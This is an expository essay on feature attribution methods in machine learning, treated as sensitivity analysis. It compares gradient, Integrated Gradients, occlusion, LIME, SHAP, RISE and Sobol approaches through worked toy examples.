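# Feature attribution as sensitivity analysis, and the problem of choosing the perturbation

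## What is sensitivity analysis, and what does a feature attribution claim?

Feature attribution is a family of techniques for explaining the predictions of machine-learning models. An attribution method takes one prediction and returns a number for each input feature, expressing how much that feature mattered to the prediction. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (Molnar, Casalicchio and Bischl, 2020), a short history of the wider field, lists debugging a model, justifying its predictions and discovering knowledge among the uses of interpretation methods.

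Sensitivity analysis, which is older than feature attribution, studies how a model's output changes when its inputs are varied. Engineers and environmental scientists use it to understand simulations too complicated to grasp from their equations. Most attribution methods work in much the same way. They change some features by tiny or large amounts, rerun the model and record how much the output changes.

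### The parts of an attribution

A model, for this purpose, is a function f that takes a list of features x = (x₁, …, x_d) and returns a number f(x), the prediction score. Suppose a lender scores applicants on two features, annual income and outstanding debt, both in thousands of dollars:

f(income, debt) = 500 + 2 × income − 4 × debt

An applicant with an income of 50 and debts of 10 scores 560. Real credit models use more features and rarely have such a readable formula, but the arithmetic is easier to follow in a toy model.

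The obvious attribution multiplies each weight by the applicant's own value, which gives +100 for income and −40 for debt. This compares the applicant with somebody who has no income and no debt. Practitioners call such a reference input the baseline and use it to represent a feature's absence. If the lender instead uses the average applicant as the baseline, with an income of 60, say, and debts of 10, the attribution becomes −20 for income and 0 for debt. Both attributions are correct for the same model and applicant, but income raises the score relative to the zero baseline and is the only reason the score is below the average applicant's.

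Many methods use more than one reference input. They generate a set of altered applicants around the real one, called a neighbourhood. Some then fit a surrogate, which is a simple model (usually linear) that imitates the original model within that neighbourhood. The perturbation scheme is the full rule for altering inputs. It specifies which features change together, by how much, to what values and with what probability, and it includes the choice of baseline or neighbourhood.

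An attribution is a claim about the model, not about the world. Molnar and colleagues give the example of a weather model that uses wet ground to predict tomorrow's weather. Wet ground carries information about today's weather, so the model can reasonably rely on it heavily, but wetting the ground would not cause rain. Similarly, an attribution of +100 for income does not mean that a pay rise would make the applicant more likely to repay.

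### Local sensitivity analysis

The simplest measure of sensitivity is the partial derivative, sᵢ = ∂f/∂xᵢ, the rate at which the output changes as one input changes with the others held fixed. For the loan score, it is 2 for income and −4 for debt at every point because the model is linear. In a nonlinear model, the derivative holds only at the point where it is calculated. Scholbeck (2024), in *Bridging Gaps in Interpretable Machine Learning*, therefore prefers finite changes, since an actual step in a feature can change the prediction by a different amount than the slope implies.

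The finite version is called one-factor-at-a-time analysis. The analyst holds every input at a nominal value, moves one input to its minimum and maximum, records the output at each, and returns that input to its nominal value before moving the next. The method is attractive because any change in the output must come from the one input that moved.

Changing one input at a time can miss interactions between inputs. Suppose the lender adds a rule that deducts 50 points from anyone whose income is below 30 and whose debts are above 15. Starting from the applicant at (50, 10), the analyst first lowers income to 20, then restores it and raises debt to 20. The rule applies in neither case, so the results are the same as if it did not exist.

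Saltelli, Aleksankina and colleagues (2017), in *Why So Many Published Sensitivity Analyses Are False*, calculate how much of the input space an analysis misses when it changes one factor at a time. In a cube of side one, moving one half from the centre along a single axis always leads to a point on the sphere that fits inside the cube, never to a corner. That sphere fills about half the cube in three dimensions but only 0.25 per cent in ten, so a ten-factor analysis leaves more than 99.75 per cent of the space unexplored. These figures measure volume, not how much a particular model's output changes in the corners. Saltelli and colleagues allow that changing one factor at a time is good enough for a model known to be linear.

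### Global sensitivity analysis and Sobol indices

Global methods vary all the inputs together over their whole ranges. The analyst treats each input as a random variable, which makes the output random too, and measures how much of the output's variance each input accounts for. Sobol indices are the best-known measure of this.

The calculation starts by splitting f into a sum of pieces: a constant, one piece for each input alone, one for each pair, and so on up to all the inputs at once. Each piece is the average output given the inputs in question, minus the smaller pieces already accounted for. *On Measuring Intrinsic Causal Attributions in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) sets out this decomposition in full. When the inputs are independent, the pieces do not correlate with one another, so their variances add up to the variance of the output. A Sobol index is one piece's share of that total.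 For a single input it is

Sᵢ = Var( E[ f(x) | xᵢ ] ) / Var( f(x) ),

which is the fraction of the output's variance that would disappear, on average, if one could fix xᵢ. The total index for an input adds every interaction in which it takes part.

Suppose the lender's analyst lets income vary uniformly from 20 to 100 and debt vary uniformly and independently from 0 to 20. With the 50-point rule, income alone accounts for about 78 per cent of the variance in scores, debt alone for about 21 per cent, and their interaction for a little under 2 per cent. The total indices, about 79 per cent for income and 22 per cent for debt, sum to more than 100 because both include the interaction. So the global analysis detects the rule that the one-at-a-time analysis missed, though the rule's share of the variance is small because it affects only 1/32 of the input space.

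For a model without a convenient formula, analysts estimate the indices by simulation. A standard method is to draw two independent samples of N input points, swap one column at a time between them, and run the model N(d + 2) times. With N = 1,000 and d = 10 input variables, that makes 12,000 runs, which take very little computation for a small classifier but a lot for a climate simulation.

### Why the ranges come first

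An output has no variance until somebody assigns a distribution to the inputs. To see how much rides on this, remove the 50-point rule again. Over the ranges just given, income accounts for 80 per cent of the variance and debt for 20. If the analyst lets both vary over intervals of the same width, 10 thousand dollars each, debt accounts for 80 per cent and income for 20. The ranking reverses, although nobody has touched the model. (For a linear model with independent uniform inputs, each share is proportional to the square of weight times width.)

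Derivatives need no distribution, but ranking features by derivative still requires deciding which changes count as equal, such as a thousand dollars of income and a thousand dollars of debt. If income is recorded in tens of thousands of dollars instead of thousands, its derivative rises from 2 to 20. Analysts who compute derivatives numerically also have to choose a step size. Razavi, Jakeman and colleagues (2021), in *The future of sensitivity analysis*, warn that users of derivative-based methods generally overlook the effect of perturbation size, which can be profound.

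Sensitivity analysts accept the dependence on ranges. Saltelli and colleagues list it among the properties a good method should have, because in their setting the ranges represent real uncertainty about the inputs. For example, a hydrologist who does not know a soil's permeability can say roughly what values it might take, and wants to learn how much that uncertainty affects a flood forecast.

The loan applicant's income, by contrast, is known from the form. Analysts can still compute Sobol indices for inputs that are not uncertain. *Interpretable and Explainable Surrogate Modeling for Simulations* (2026) describes the usual method, which is to treat such inputs as random, typically with a uniform distribution over the design space. The mathematics is the same, but the distribution is now a convention, and the resulting shares of variance depend on it just as much as before.

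### From engineering models to neural networks

*An annotated timeline of sensitivity analysis* (Tarantola, Ferretti and colleagues, 2024) starts in 1905, when the statistician Karl Pearson proposed the correlation ratio, which analysts now also call the first-order index. Ronald Fisher's work on the design of experiments followed in the 1920s and 1930s. In the early 1970s chemists began using Fourier analysis to measure sensitivities, and Sobol' published his variance-based framework in 1993.

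Engineering and environmental science dominate the resulting literature. Practice still lags well behind theory. In a survey of more than 16,000 publications, Tarantola and colleagues found that global methods still accounted for only about a fifth.

Neural networks made derivatives popular again, because the procedure that trains a network also yields its derivatives with little extra computation. During the 1990s researchers ranked a network's inputs by the size of the output's partial derivatives and discarded the lowest-ranked. Molnar and colleagues date the surge of interest in explaining models to around 2015, after deep networks had begun to win image-recognition contests. The attribution methods now in common use date from about that time. They include gradient-based saliency maps for images, LIME (which fits a local surrogate) and SHAP (which uses a rule from game theory for dividing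 a payoff).

Feature attribution research now uses tools from sensitivity analysis. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) treats attribution as measuring what each variable contributes to a model's decision score, alone and in combination with others. It measures these contributions with Sobol indices, which it estimates by perturbing the variables at random.

### One field or two?

Scholbeck, Moosbauer and colleagues (2023) go further in *Position Paper* and hold that all of interpretable machine learning is a form of sensitivity analysis. They describe an explanation method as a function with three inputs (the trained model, the method's own settings, and the data used to query the model) and one output, the explanation. On this view, every method computes how one quantity in the machine-learning process responds to another. This also means one can run a sensitivity analysis on the explanation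 itself, for example by varying the width of LIME's neighbourhood and measuring how the surrogate's prediction for one applicant changes.

The general thesis is hard to dispute, partly because it is so broad. If sensitivity analysis is the study of how inputs influence outputs, few explanations of a model could fall outside it, though Scholbeck and colleagues do not claim that every conceivable interpretation fits. The specific correspondences are more persuasive. The decomposition behind Sobol indices goes back to a 1948 paper by the statistician Wassily Hoeffding, and Scholbeck and colleagues argue that machine-learning researchers later redeveloped the same approach under another name. Both communities also adopted Shapley values, the game-theoretic rule behind SHAP, within a few years of each other.

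Molnar and colleagues had been more careful in 2020. They sort interpretation methods into those that analyse a model's components, those that study its sensitivity and those that fit surrogates. In a footnote, they warn readers not to confuse the second group with the research field of sensitivity analysis, which overlaps with it but uses different methods and handles the distribution of the input data differently. This conflicts less with the position paper than it may seem, because their abstract already urges the interpretability field to learn from sensitivity analysis, and two of the three authors, Casalicchio and Bischl, later signed the position paper.

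The position paper explains why the two fields still differ on input distributions even after they are reconciled. An engineer's simulation encodes physical laws, so the engineer can reasonably query it anywhere in the design space. A machine-learning model has learned from data in which features depend on one another, and large regions of its input space contain little or no data. Its predictions there reflect no process that generated the data. Sensitivity analysts have a similar problem. Razavi and colleagues report that nearly all applications assume uncorrelated inputs, and that ignoring correlations can bias the results or even falsify them. The problem therefore seems to differ between the fields only in degree, and to be harder in machine learning.

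The two fields also differ in how they decide what importance means. A sensitivity analyst usually starts with a purpose, such as finding the input most worth measuring better or finding inputs that can safely be held fixed, and then picks an index that suits it. Scholbeck and colleagues observe that in machine learning, the method often determines what importance means. They also note that no definition of true feature importance exists and that scores from different methods often cannot be compared.

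### Fidelity, and the critique

Without a true answer to check against, researchers often check an explanation against the model. Fidelity is a score for how well an explanation predicts the model's outputs on a stated set of perturbed inputs. One common form is the average squared gap between the model f and the explanation g,

E[ (f(z) − g(z))² ], with z drawn from the chosen neighbourhood,

where a smaller gap means higher fidelity. Faithfulness is the broader property that such scores try to capture, namely that the explanation reflects what the model actually relies on.

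Suppose the lender restores the 50-point rule but explains the applicant's score with the linear formula alone. The explanation has no error on altered applicants with incomes from 40 to 60 and debts from 5 to 15, but its average squared error is about 78 when applicants are drawn uniformly from the full ranges, because it is wrong by 50 points in one case out of 32.

These facts lead to two criticisms of feature attribution. First, an attribution depends on the perturbation scheme as well as the model, so two reasonable schemes can rank the same features differently for the same prediction. Second, a fidelity test that scores explanations on perturbed inputs also requires choosing a scheme, so a high score may show only that the explanation and the test perturb inputs in similar ways.

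One can accept that attributions depend on the choice of perturbation and see no harm in it. A comparison with the average applicant, for example, can give a lender a clear answer to a clear question. The claim about fidelity would be more serious if true, because researchers use fidelity scores to decide which attribution methods are better.

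## How do gradient and perturbation methods measure the effect of changing a feature?

Some attribution methods nudge a feature, and others take it away. Gradient methods use derivatives, which describe how a model responds to vanishingly small changes. Perturbation methods mask, replace or resample features outright and run the model again. The two approaches can disagree even about a model with a single feature, such as

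f(x) = min(x, 1).

The output rises with x until x reaches 1, then stays at 1. Suppose an analyst wants to explain the prediction at x = 2, where the output is 1. This is like explaining the credit score of an applicant whose income is well above the level at which the score stops rising. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) uses the same function, written as 1 − ReLU(1 − x). ReLU, a standard building block of neural networks, returns its input if the input is positive and zero otherwise, so flat stretches like this are common in real networks.

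### The plain gradient

The simplest gradient method scores each feature by the partial derivative of the output at the input being explained:

φᵢ = ∂f/∂xᵢ,

where φᵢ is the attribution of feature i. The change is infinitesimal and affects one feature at a time. Zhang, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability*, trace the method to work by Baehrens and colleagues in 2010, among others, and its popularity for images to Simonyan and colleagues in 2013. In an image classifier, f is the score for one class, such as "dog", and the features are pixels. The gradient then has one number per pixel, which the analyst can display as a picture called a saliency map.

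A forward pass computes the output and stores the intermediate results. A backward pass then applies the chain rule from the output back to the input, which yields the derivatives for all the pixels at once without running any altered image through the network. Text needs an extra step because a word cannot change by a tiny amount. The network first turns each word into a list of numbers called an embedding. The analyst differentiates with respect to those numbers and combines the results for each word.

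Simonyan and colleagues took the absolute value of the derivative. *Towards Better Understanding of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017) explains that this picks out the features that need to change least for the output to change most. Taking the absolute value also discards the sign. For the lender's linear formula, the absolute gradient is 2 for income and 4 for debt, which doesn't show that debt lowers the score.

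For min(x, 1) at x = 2, the gradient is 0, with or without the absolute value.

### Saturation

The zero is an example of saturation, in which a feature has moved the output to a flat part of the function, where further small changes have no effect. *Robust Explainability* (Nielsen, Dera and colleagues, 2021) explains the problem with the same one-ReLU network, in which the input can change a great deal above x = 1 while the output and the gradient stay the same.

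The gradient can understate a feature's effect even where the function is not exactly flat. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) gives the example f(x) = 1 − e^(−5x). The output rises from 0 to about 0.993 between x = 0 and x = 1, but the gradient at x = 1 is only about 0.034, so an analyst who looked only at the gradient would conclude that x hardly matters.

Sundararajan and colleagues regard this as a failure. They propose an axiom called sensitivity: if an input and a baseline differ in one feature and the model gives them different predictions, that feature must receive a non-zero attribution. The plain gradient violates the axiom, since moving x from 0 to 2 changes the output from 0 to 1, yet the gradient at x = 2 is 0. However, the axiom assumes a comparison with a baseline, which the plain gradient does not make. The gradient measures the effect of a small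 change from the current input. Its value of 0 correctly reflects that a pay rise would do nothing for an applicant already past the ceiling, but not that the applicant would lose the whole score with no income.

Sundararajan and colleagues also say that gradients tend to highlight irrelevant features in practice, and they give a photograph of a fireboat as an example. This is weaker evidence than the algebra, because calling a pixel irrelevant relies on a human judgment about what the network should use.

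### Gradient times input

A common variant multiplies each derivative by the feature's own value:

φᵢ = xᵢ × ∂f/∂xᵢ.

For the lender's linear formula, this reproduces the earlier attribution relative to a baseline of zero, +100 for income and −40 for debt. The plain gradient ranks debt first and the product ranks income first. Ancona and colleagues describe the plain gradient as local attribution, which concerns tiny changes around the input, and the product as global attribution, which concerns a feature's effect relative to a baseline. (Neither is global in the sensitivity analyst's sense, since both explain a single applicant.)

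Changing the units in which the lender records income changes the derivative but not the product of the derivative and the recorded value, because the changes in the two factors cancel out. The product still depends on where zero lies on the scale, so a pixel whose value is zero always scores zero, however much the model depends on it.

Shrikumar and colleagues introduced multiplying the gradient by the input in 2016 to make attribution maps sharper. Ancona and colleagues point out that it is unclear how much of the sharpness comes from the image itself, since the map is partly a copy of it. The multiplication also doesn't fix saturation. For min(x, 1) at x = 2, the gradient is 0, so the product is 2 × 0 = 0.

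### SmoothGrad

Saliency maps for deep networks often look like static, because the gradient can change abruptly between nearly identical images. SmoothGrad, which Smilkov and colleagues introduced in 2017, averages the gradient over noisy copies of the input. The analyst adds independent Gaussian noise to every feature, computes the gradient at the noisy input, and repeats this n times:

φᵢ = (1/n) × Σₖ ∂f/∂xᵢ (x + εₖ), with each εₖ drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ.

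The noise moves all the features by a finite amount, and the derivative then measures the response to a tiny change from the new position.

In the running example, the derivative is 1 where the noisy input is below 1, and 0 elsewhere. At x = 2 with σ = 1, the noise must be below −1 for the derivative to be 1. This has a probability of about 0.16, so SmoothGrad gives about 0.16 on average. It gives about 0.02 with σ = 0.5 and about 0.31 with σ = 2. The result also varies with the random draws of noise. With 50 noisy copies and σ = 1, the standard error is about 0.05, or about a third of the average.

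Sarpong and Commey point out that the average gradient over the noisy inputs is exactly the gradient of a smoothed model, whose output at each point is the original model's average output over the noise. Smoothing min(x, 1) rounds off the corner at x = 1 and spreads some of the slope into the region that used to be flat. The interpretation fails if the analyst averages the absolute values of the gradients instead. For f(x) = |x| at x = 0, the derivative is +1 for half of the noisy inputs and −1 for the other half. The signed average is 0, which is the slope of the smoothed function at its lowest point, while the average of the absolute values is 1.

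SmoothGrad helps with saturation only if the noise is large enough to move the input out of the flat region. The 0.16 it gives is still a slope, in units of output per unit of x, so it does not measure how much of the output of 1 is due to x.

### Integrated Gradients

Integrated Gradients, the method that Sundararajan and colleagues propose, does say how much. It starts from a baseline x′, moves in a straight line to the input x, and adds up the gradient along the way:

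φᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ ( x′ + α(x − x′) ) dα.

At α = 0 the model receives the baseline, and at α = 1 it receives the actual input. In between, every feature is the same fraction of the way from its baseline value to its actual one. If the baseline is a black image, the photograph gets steadily brighter along the path.

For min(x, 1) with a baseline of 0, the derivative is 1 on the first half of the path from 0 to 2 and 0 on the second half, so its average is 0.5. Multiplying by the distance of 2 gives an attribution of 1. The gradient at x = 2 is 0, but the path also includes values below 1, where the function increases. The attribution therefore depends on the baseline. If the baseline were 1.5, the function would be flat along the whole path and the attribution would be 0.

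The result equals f(2) − f(0) because Integrated Gradients satisfies completeness, which means that the attributions always add up to the difference between the output at the input and the output at the baseline. Completeness determines the attribution when there is only one feature, but with several features it determines only the total, and the split between features depends on the path.

Computers approximate the integral with a sum. With five steps, the analyst evaluates the gradient at x = 0.4, 0.8, 1.2, 1.6 and 2.0. The gradients are 1, 1, 0, 0 and 0, which average 0.4 and give an attribution of 0.8 instead of 1. With 300 steps, the error is at most 1 per cent. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually bring the sum within 5 per cent of the integral, though they used 100 to 1,000 for a highly nonlinear translation model. They recommend checking that the attributions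 add up to the right total and using more steps if they do not. This check can reveal an inaccurate sum but not a badly chosen baseline.

"Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks" recommends a baseline input that scores near zero and conveys a complete absence of signal. It uses a black image for image models and all-zero embeddings for text models, though the all-zero embeddings do not correspond to any real sentence. How much the attribution changes with the baseline is a large subject in itself.

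The method has helped find real faults. Sundararajan and colleagues applied it to a network that predicts whether a molecule is active against a biological target, and noticed that several atoms received identical attributions even though they were bonded to different atoms. This happened because the network's design did not fully combine information about atoms with information about pairs of atoms. They also found that the word "charles" triggered a question-classification model to predict a yes-or-no answer.

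DeepLIFT, a related method, replaces the path with a single large step. It runs the network on the baseline and on the input, and at each nonlinear unit it uses the change in the unit's output divided by the change in its input instead of the derivative. In the running example, the input to the ReLU falls from 1 to −1 and its output falls from 1 to 0, a ratio of one half. Carrying this ratio through to the input also gives an attribution of 1. Sundararajan and colleagues object that DeepLIFT, unlike gradients, can give different attributions for two networks that compute the same function, because it depends on how the network is built from its units.

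### Occlusion and Prediction Difference Analysis

Occlusion is the most direct of the perturbation methods. Zeiler and Fergus introduced it for image classifiers in 2014. The analyst covers a patch of the image with a grey square, runs the network, records the change in the score, and moves the square to the next position. For a group of features P,

φ_P = f(x) − f(x with P replaced by a reference value).

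For min(x, 1) at x = 2, replacing x with 0 changes the output from 1 to 0, so the attribution is 1. This step is large enough to leave the region x ≥ 1, where the function is flat. Replacing x with 1.5 instead gives an attribution of 0, because 1.5 is still in that region.

The attributions also depend on the size of the patch. Ancona and colleagues occluded one image with patches of different sizes, and the attributions concentrated on the main subject only when the patches were large. A small patch leaves most of the object visible, so the network can often still recognise it.

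Occlusion has a saturation problem of its own, which appears when two features can do the same job. Split the running example in two, so that

g(x₁, x₂) = min(x₁ + x₂, 1) at x₁ = x₂ = 1.

Setting either feature to 0 leaves the output at 1, so occlusion assigns 0 to both, even though setting both to 0 lowers the output to 0. A photograph of two dogs could behave the same way if either dog is enough for the network to predict "dog". Occlusion shares this weakness with other one-factor-at-a-time analysis. Integrated Gradients changes both features together, and from a baseline of zero it assigns one half to each.

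Prediction Difference Analysis, which Zintgraf and colleagues published in 2017, keeps the one-at-a-time design but does not use a fixed replacement. It averages the output over the values that feature i could plausibly take given the rest of the input:

φᵢ = f(x) − E[ f(X) | every feature except i equals its value in x ].

To measure how a patch of sky in a photograph affects the network's score, the analyst would generate several plausible fillings for the patch from the pixels around it, run the network on each filled-in image, and subtract the average score from the original image's score. This is meant to avoid showing the network unnatural images, but it requires a second model to generate the fillings.

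With only one feature, Prediction Difference Analysis has no other features to condition on, so it averages the output over the whole distribution of x. If x is uniform between 0 and 4, the average output is 0.875 and the attribution at x = 2 is 0.125. Occlusion gives 1 for the same prediction because it compares the output at x = 2 with the output at 0. Prediction Difference Analysis gives a smaller value because it compares the output at x = 2 with the average over all values of x, most of which lie on the flat part of the function.

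### LIME

LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced in 2016, removes many features at once and uses regression to separate their effects. It first divides the input into units that people can recognise, such as patches of an image or words of a text. A mask z marks each unit with a 1 if it is kept and a 0 if it is removed. Zhang and colleagues stress that the regression model, called the surrogate, takes these ones and zeros as its inputs, not the original feature values. Its coefficients therefore describe the effect of a unit's presence.

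The analyst draws a large number of random masks, builds the masked input x_z for each, and runs the model on all of them. Each mask gets a weight π(z) that falls with its distance from the original input, so that a picture with one missing patch counts for more than a picture with most of its patches missing. Finally, the analyst fits a linear surrogate by minimising

Σ_z π(z) × ( f(x_z) − w₀ − Σᵢ wᵢ zᵢ )² + a penalty for complexity.

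The coefficient wᵢ is the attribution of unit i. The penalty keeps the number of non-zero coefficients small, so the explanation is short enough to read.

The running example has only two masks. The output is 1 when the mask keeps x and 0 when it replaces x with 0. The line through these two points has a slope of 1 whatever weights LIME gives them, so LIME without a penalty gives x an attribution of 1.

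The weights start to matter with two features. For g at (1, 1), three of the four masks give an output of 1, and only the mask that removes both features gives 0. With equal weights, the regression assigns one half to each feature. If the weight instead halves with every feature a mask removes, the mask that removes both counts for less, and each attribution falls to one third. If the analyst gives that mask no weight, both attributions fall to 0, as in occlusion.

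Sundararajan and colleagues object that LIME can violate their sensitivity axiom, because the neighbourhood may lie entirely within a flat region of the function. Whether it does depends on how LIME builds the neighbourhood. With masks and a baseline of 0, the neighbourhood of x = 2 always includes 0. If the analyst instead samples x between 1.5 and 2.5, every output is 1 and the surrogate is a horizontal line.

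### Shapley values and KernelSHAP

The Shapley value, the game-theoretic rule behind SHAP, treats the features as players who share a payoff. The payoff of a set of features S is v(S), the model's output when only the features in S are present. The attribution averages what feature i adds to every possible set of the other features:

φᵢ = Σ_S [ |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ],

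where the sum runs over all sets S that do not contain i, and |S| is the number of features in S.

The factorials come from averaging over all the orders in which the features can be added, one at a time, to an empty input. The Shapley value of feature i is the average change in the output when i is added. For g at (1, 1), with zero standing for absence, adding the first feature raises the output from 0 to 1 and adding the second changes nothing. Each feature comes first in half of the orders, so each has a Shapley value of one half. The changes along any one order add up to the total change, so the Shapley value also satisfies completeness.

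The Shapley value agrees with Integrated Gradients for g, but the two methods can differ. Sundararajan and colleagues consider min(x₁, x₂) at the input (1, 3) with a baseline of (0, 0). Integrated Gradients gives x₁ the full credit of 1 and x₂ none, because x₁ is the smaller of the two along the straight line from the baseline to the input. The Shapley value gives each one half, because the output stays at 0 until both have been changed from 0. Sundararajan and colleagues advocate Integrated Gradients, but they concede that preferring either answer seems "somewhat subjective".

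An exact calculation needs v(S) for all 2^d sets, which is more than a million for 20 features. KernelSHAP, the method that Lundberg and Lee introduced in 2017, avoids this by fitting a linear surrogate to masked inputs, much as LIME does. It has no complexity penalty, and its weights are

π(z) = (d − 1) / [ C(d, |z|) × |z| × (d − |z|) ],

where |z| is the number of features that the mask keeps and C(d, |z|) is the number of masks that keep that many.

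These weights are largest for masks that keep nearly all or nearly none of the features, so they don't measure closeness to the original input. With ten features, a mask that keeps nine or only one has a weight of 0.1, while a mask that keeps five has one seventieth of that. The formula is infinite for the empty mask and the full mask, so KernelSHAP requires the surrogate to match the model exactly on those two. For g, this fixes the intercept at 0 and makes the coefficients add up to 1. The two remaining masks have equal weight, and the best fit again makes each coefficient one half. Lundberg and Lee proved that using all the masks recovers the Shapley values exactly. In practice, analysts sample a small fraction of the masks, so the results are estimates.

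None of this settles what it means for a feature to be absent. KernelSHAP usually replaces absent features with values from reference data, chosen without regard to the features that are still present, and averages the model's outputs. For min(x, 1) at x = 2, a single reference value of 0 gives an attribution of 1, while reference values spread evenly from 0 to 4 give 0.125.

### RISE and the Sobol method

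RISE, which Petsiuk, Das and Saenko published in 2018, uses random masks but no regression. It scores each feature by the average output over the masks that keep it. If each mask keeps feature i with probability p, and the analyst draws N masks, then

φᵢ = (1/(N p)) × Σₙ f(x masked by z⁽ⁿ⁾) × zᵢ⁽ⁿ⁾.

For min(x, 1) at x = 2, every mask that keeps x gives an output of 1, so x gets a score of 1. RISE does not subtract the output when the feature is absent, so even an irrelevant feature can get a positive score. If we add a second feature that does not appear in the formula and set p to one half, the masks that keep the second feature also keep x half the time. Their average output is 0.5, so the second feature gets a score of 0.5. RISE scores are therefore informative only when compared with each other. The missing subtraction also means that they do not in general add up to the change in the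 output.

Fel and colleagues applied Sobol indices to image classifiers in 2021. Their masks assign each region of the image a random number between 0 and 1. A value of 1 leaves the region as it is, 0 replaces it with the baseline, and values in between replace it partly. A region's attribution is its total Sobol index, which is the share of the variance in the network's score across masks that is due to the region, including its interactions with other regions.

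When a function has only one feature, that feature accounts for all the variance, so the index of 1 for min(x, 1) is uninformative. The index is more informative for the two-feature function g. If the masks are uniform and independent, each feature alone accounts for 40 per cent of the variance and their interaction for the other 20, so each has a total index of 60 per cent. Occlusion, which moves one feature at a time from the same starting point, gave both 0. But a share of variance has no sign, so the index alone cannot show whether a region raises or lowers the score.

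### Three choices behind the removal methods

*Explaining by Removing* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) identifies 26 methods that measure the influence of features by removing groups of them. It describes each method by three choices: how the method removes features, which behaviour of the model it records, and how it summarises the results. The table shows where the perturbation methods above fall in this scheme.

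| Method | Removal | Output recorded | Summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | Replace with zero | Prediction | Remove one feature or patch at a time |
| Prediction Difference Analysis | Average over values likely given the other features | Prediction | Remove one feature or patch at a time |
| LIME for images | Replace with default values | Prediction | Coefficients of a linear surrogate |
| LIME for tables | Draw from a replacement distribution | Prediction | Coefficients of a linear surrogate |
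| KernelSHAP | Average over values drawn without regard to the other features | Prediction | Shapley value |
| RISE | Replace with zero | Prediction | Average output when the feature is present |

Most models cannot run with a feature missing, so an analyst who removes one must choose what to put in its place. A network that takes 10,000 pixel values, for example, still needs 10,000 numbers after some pixels are removed. Some methods avoid artificial inputs by training a separate model for each subset of features, but they then explain a collection of models instead of the original one.

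The second choice is easy to overlook because all six rows record the prediction. Other methods record the loss, which measures how wrong the prediction is. Suppose the correct answer in the running example is 0. The model outputs 1, so its squared error is 1. Replacing x with 0 reduces both the output and the error to 0. An analyst recording the prediction would say that x contributed 1, while one recording the loss would say that x caused the whole error. Recording the loss over an entire dataset produces a global method. For example, the permutation test shuffles one feature's values across the dataset and records how much the loss increases.

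The third choice, the summary, is needed because there are too many subsets to look at. A shorter version of the paper, *Feature Removal Is a Unifying Principle for Model Explanation Methods* (2020), describes how the three choices fit together. The first two define a set function, which gives the model's behaviour for every subset of features, like v(S) in the Shapley value. The summary condenses that function into something a person can read. For g at (1, 1) with a baseline of zero, the set function is 0 for the empty set and 1 for the other three subsets. Occlusion condenses these values to 0 for each feature, the Shapley value to one half and RISE to 1. The model, the baseline and the recorded output are the same in all three cases, so the disagreement comes entirely from the summary.

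Covert and colleagues say that the three choices can be combined in any way, and in their experiments they combine them to create more than 60 new methods. Researchers can therefore change one choice at a time and see its effect, which they can't do by comparing, for example, RISE and KernelSHAP.

The scheme deals with features that are either present or absent. Gradient methods fall outside it because a tiny change to a feature does not remove it. The Sobol method fits only loosely because a mask value such as 0.4 partly removes a region.

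### What each method costs

Most of the computation needed to produce an explanation goes into running the model. The next table compares the methods on a 224-by-224-pixel image divided into 196 square patches. The sample sizes in the last column are illustrative, except for the Integrated Gradients range.

| Method | Number of runs | Example with 196 patches |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient, gradient times input | 1 forward and 1 backward pass | 1 of each |
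| SmoothGrad | n forward and backward passes | 50 of each |
| Integrated Gradients | m forward and backward passes | 20 to 300 of each |
| Occlusion | d + 1 queries | 197 |
| Prediction Difference Analysis | K fillings for each patch, plus 1 | 1,961 with K = 10 |
| LIME | M queries | 1,000 |
| KernelSHAP | M masks × R reference inputs | 1,000 with R = 1 |
| Exact Shapley value | 2^d subsets × R reference inputs | about 10⁵⁹ with R = 1 |
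| RISE | N queries | 4,000 |
| Sobol method | N(d + 2) queries | 6,336 with N = 32 |

The number of passes in the first three rows does not depend on the number of features. A gradient, for example, takes one backward pass for an image of any size. According to Zhang and colleagues, perturbation takes at least d queries for d features. Occluding each of the 50,176 pixels separately would take 50,177 queries, so analysts group pixels into patches. Ancona and colleagues write that perturbation methods can take hours for a single image, citing Prediction Difference Analysis as an example.

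LIME, KernelSHAP and RISE let the analyst choose the number of queries, but fewer queries make the attributions noisier. A linear surrogate with 196 patches and an intercept has 197 coefficients, so 1,000 masks provide only about five observations per coefficient. Sundararajan and colleagues note that adding the pixels of a 100-by-100 image one at a time takes 10,000 queries for a single random order, and the Shapley value averages over many orders.

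Gradient methods run a backward pass, which requires access to the inside of a differentiable model, whereas perturbation methods only require the ability to submit inputs and read the scores. Decision trees have no useful gradient even with full access, because their output is a series of flat steps. For ensembles of trees, however, an algorithm called TreeSHAP uses the structure of the trees to compute exact Shapley values. Sarpong and Commey give its running time as proportional to the number of trees, the number of leaves and the square of the depth, instead of 2^d.

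## Do these methods share one foundation?

Common attribution methods have different motivations. LIME came from the idea of approximating a model, SHAP from game theory, and SmoothGrad from the wish for cleaner saliency maps. In *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022) argue that eight popular methods nevertheless all fit a linear model to f around the input and report its coefficients as attributions. The methods differ only in the neighbourhood over which they fit the linear model and in the loss, the measure of misfit they minimise.

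If this is right, it accounts for much of the disagreement between methods. A curved function has different slopes in different places, so linear models fitted to different neighbourhoods will usually have different coefficients. (Han and colleagues also derive a "no free lunch" theorem, by which no single explanation fits best over every neighbourhood.)

### Local function approximation

The framework starts with the input x and a random perturbation ξ. It combines them either by addition, as x + ξ, or by multiplication, as x ⊙ ξ, which multiplies each feature by its own entry of ξ. Write x_ξ for the result. From a class G of simple models, the framework then picks the one with the smallest expected loss:

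g* = argmin over g in G of E[ ℓ(f, g, x, ξ) ], with ξ drawn from the chosen distribution.

Han and colleagues require only that the expected value of the loss ℓ be zero if and only if g agrees with f on every perturbed input. This rules out, for example, a loss that ignores f.

All eight methods use linear models and one of two losses. Squared error is the square of f(x_ξ) − g. Gradient matching is the squared length of ∇f − ∇g, where both gradients are with respect to ξ. Functions that differ by a constant have the same gradient, so gradient matching determines g only up to a constant.

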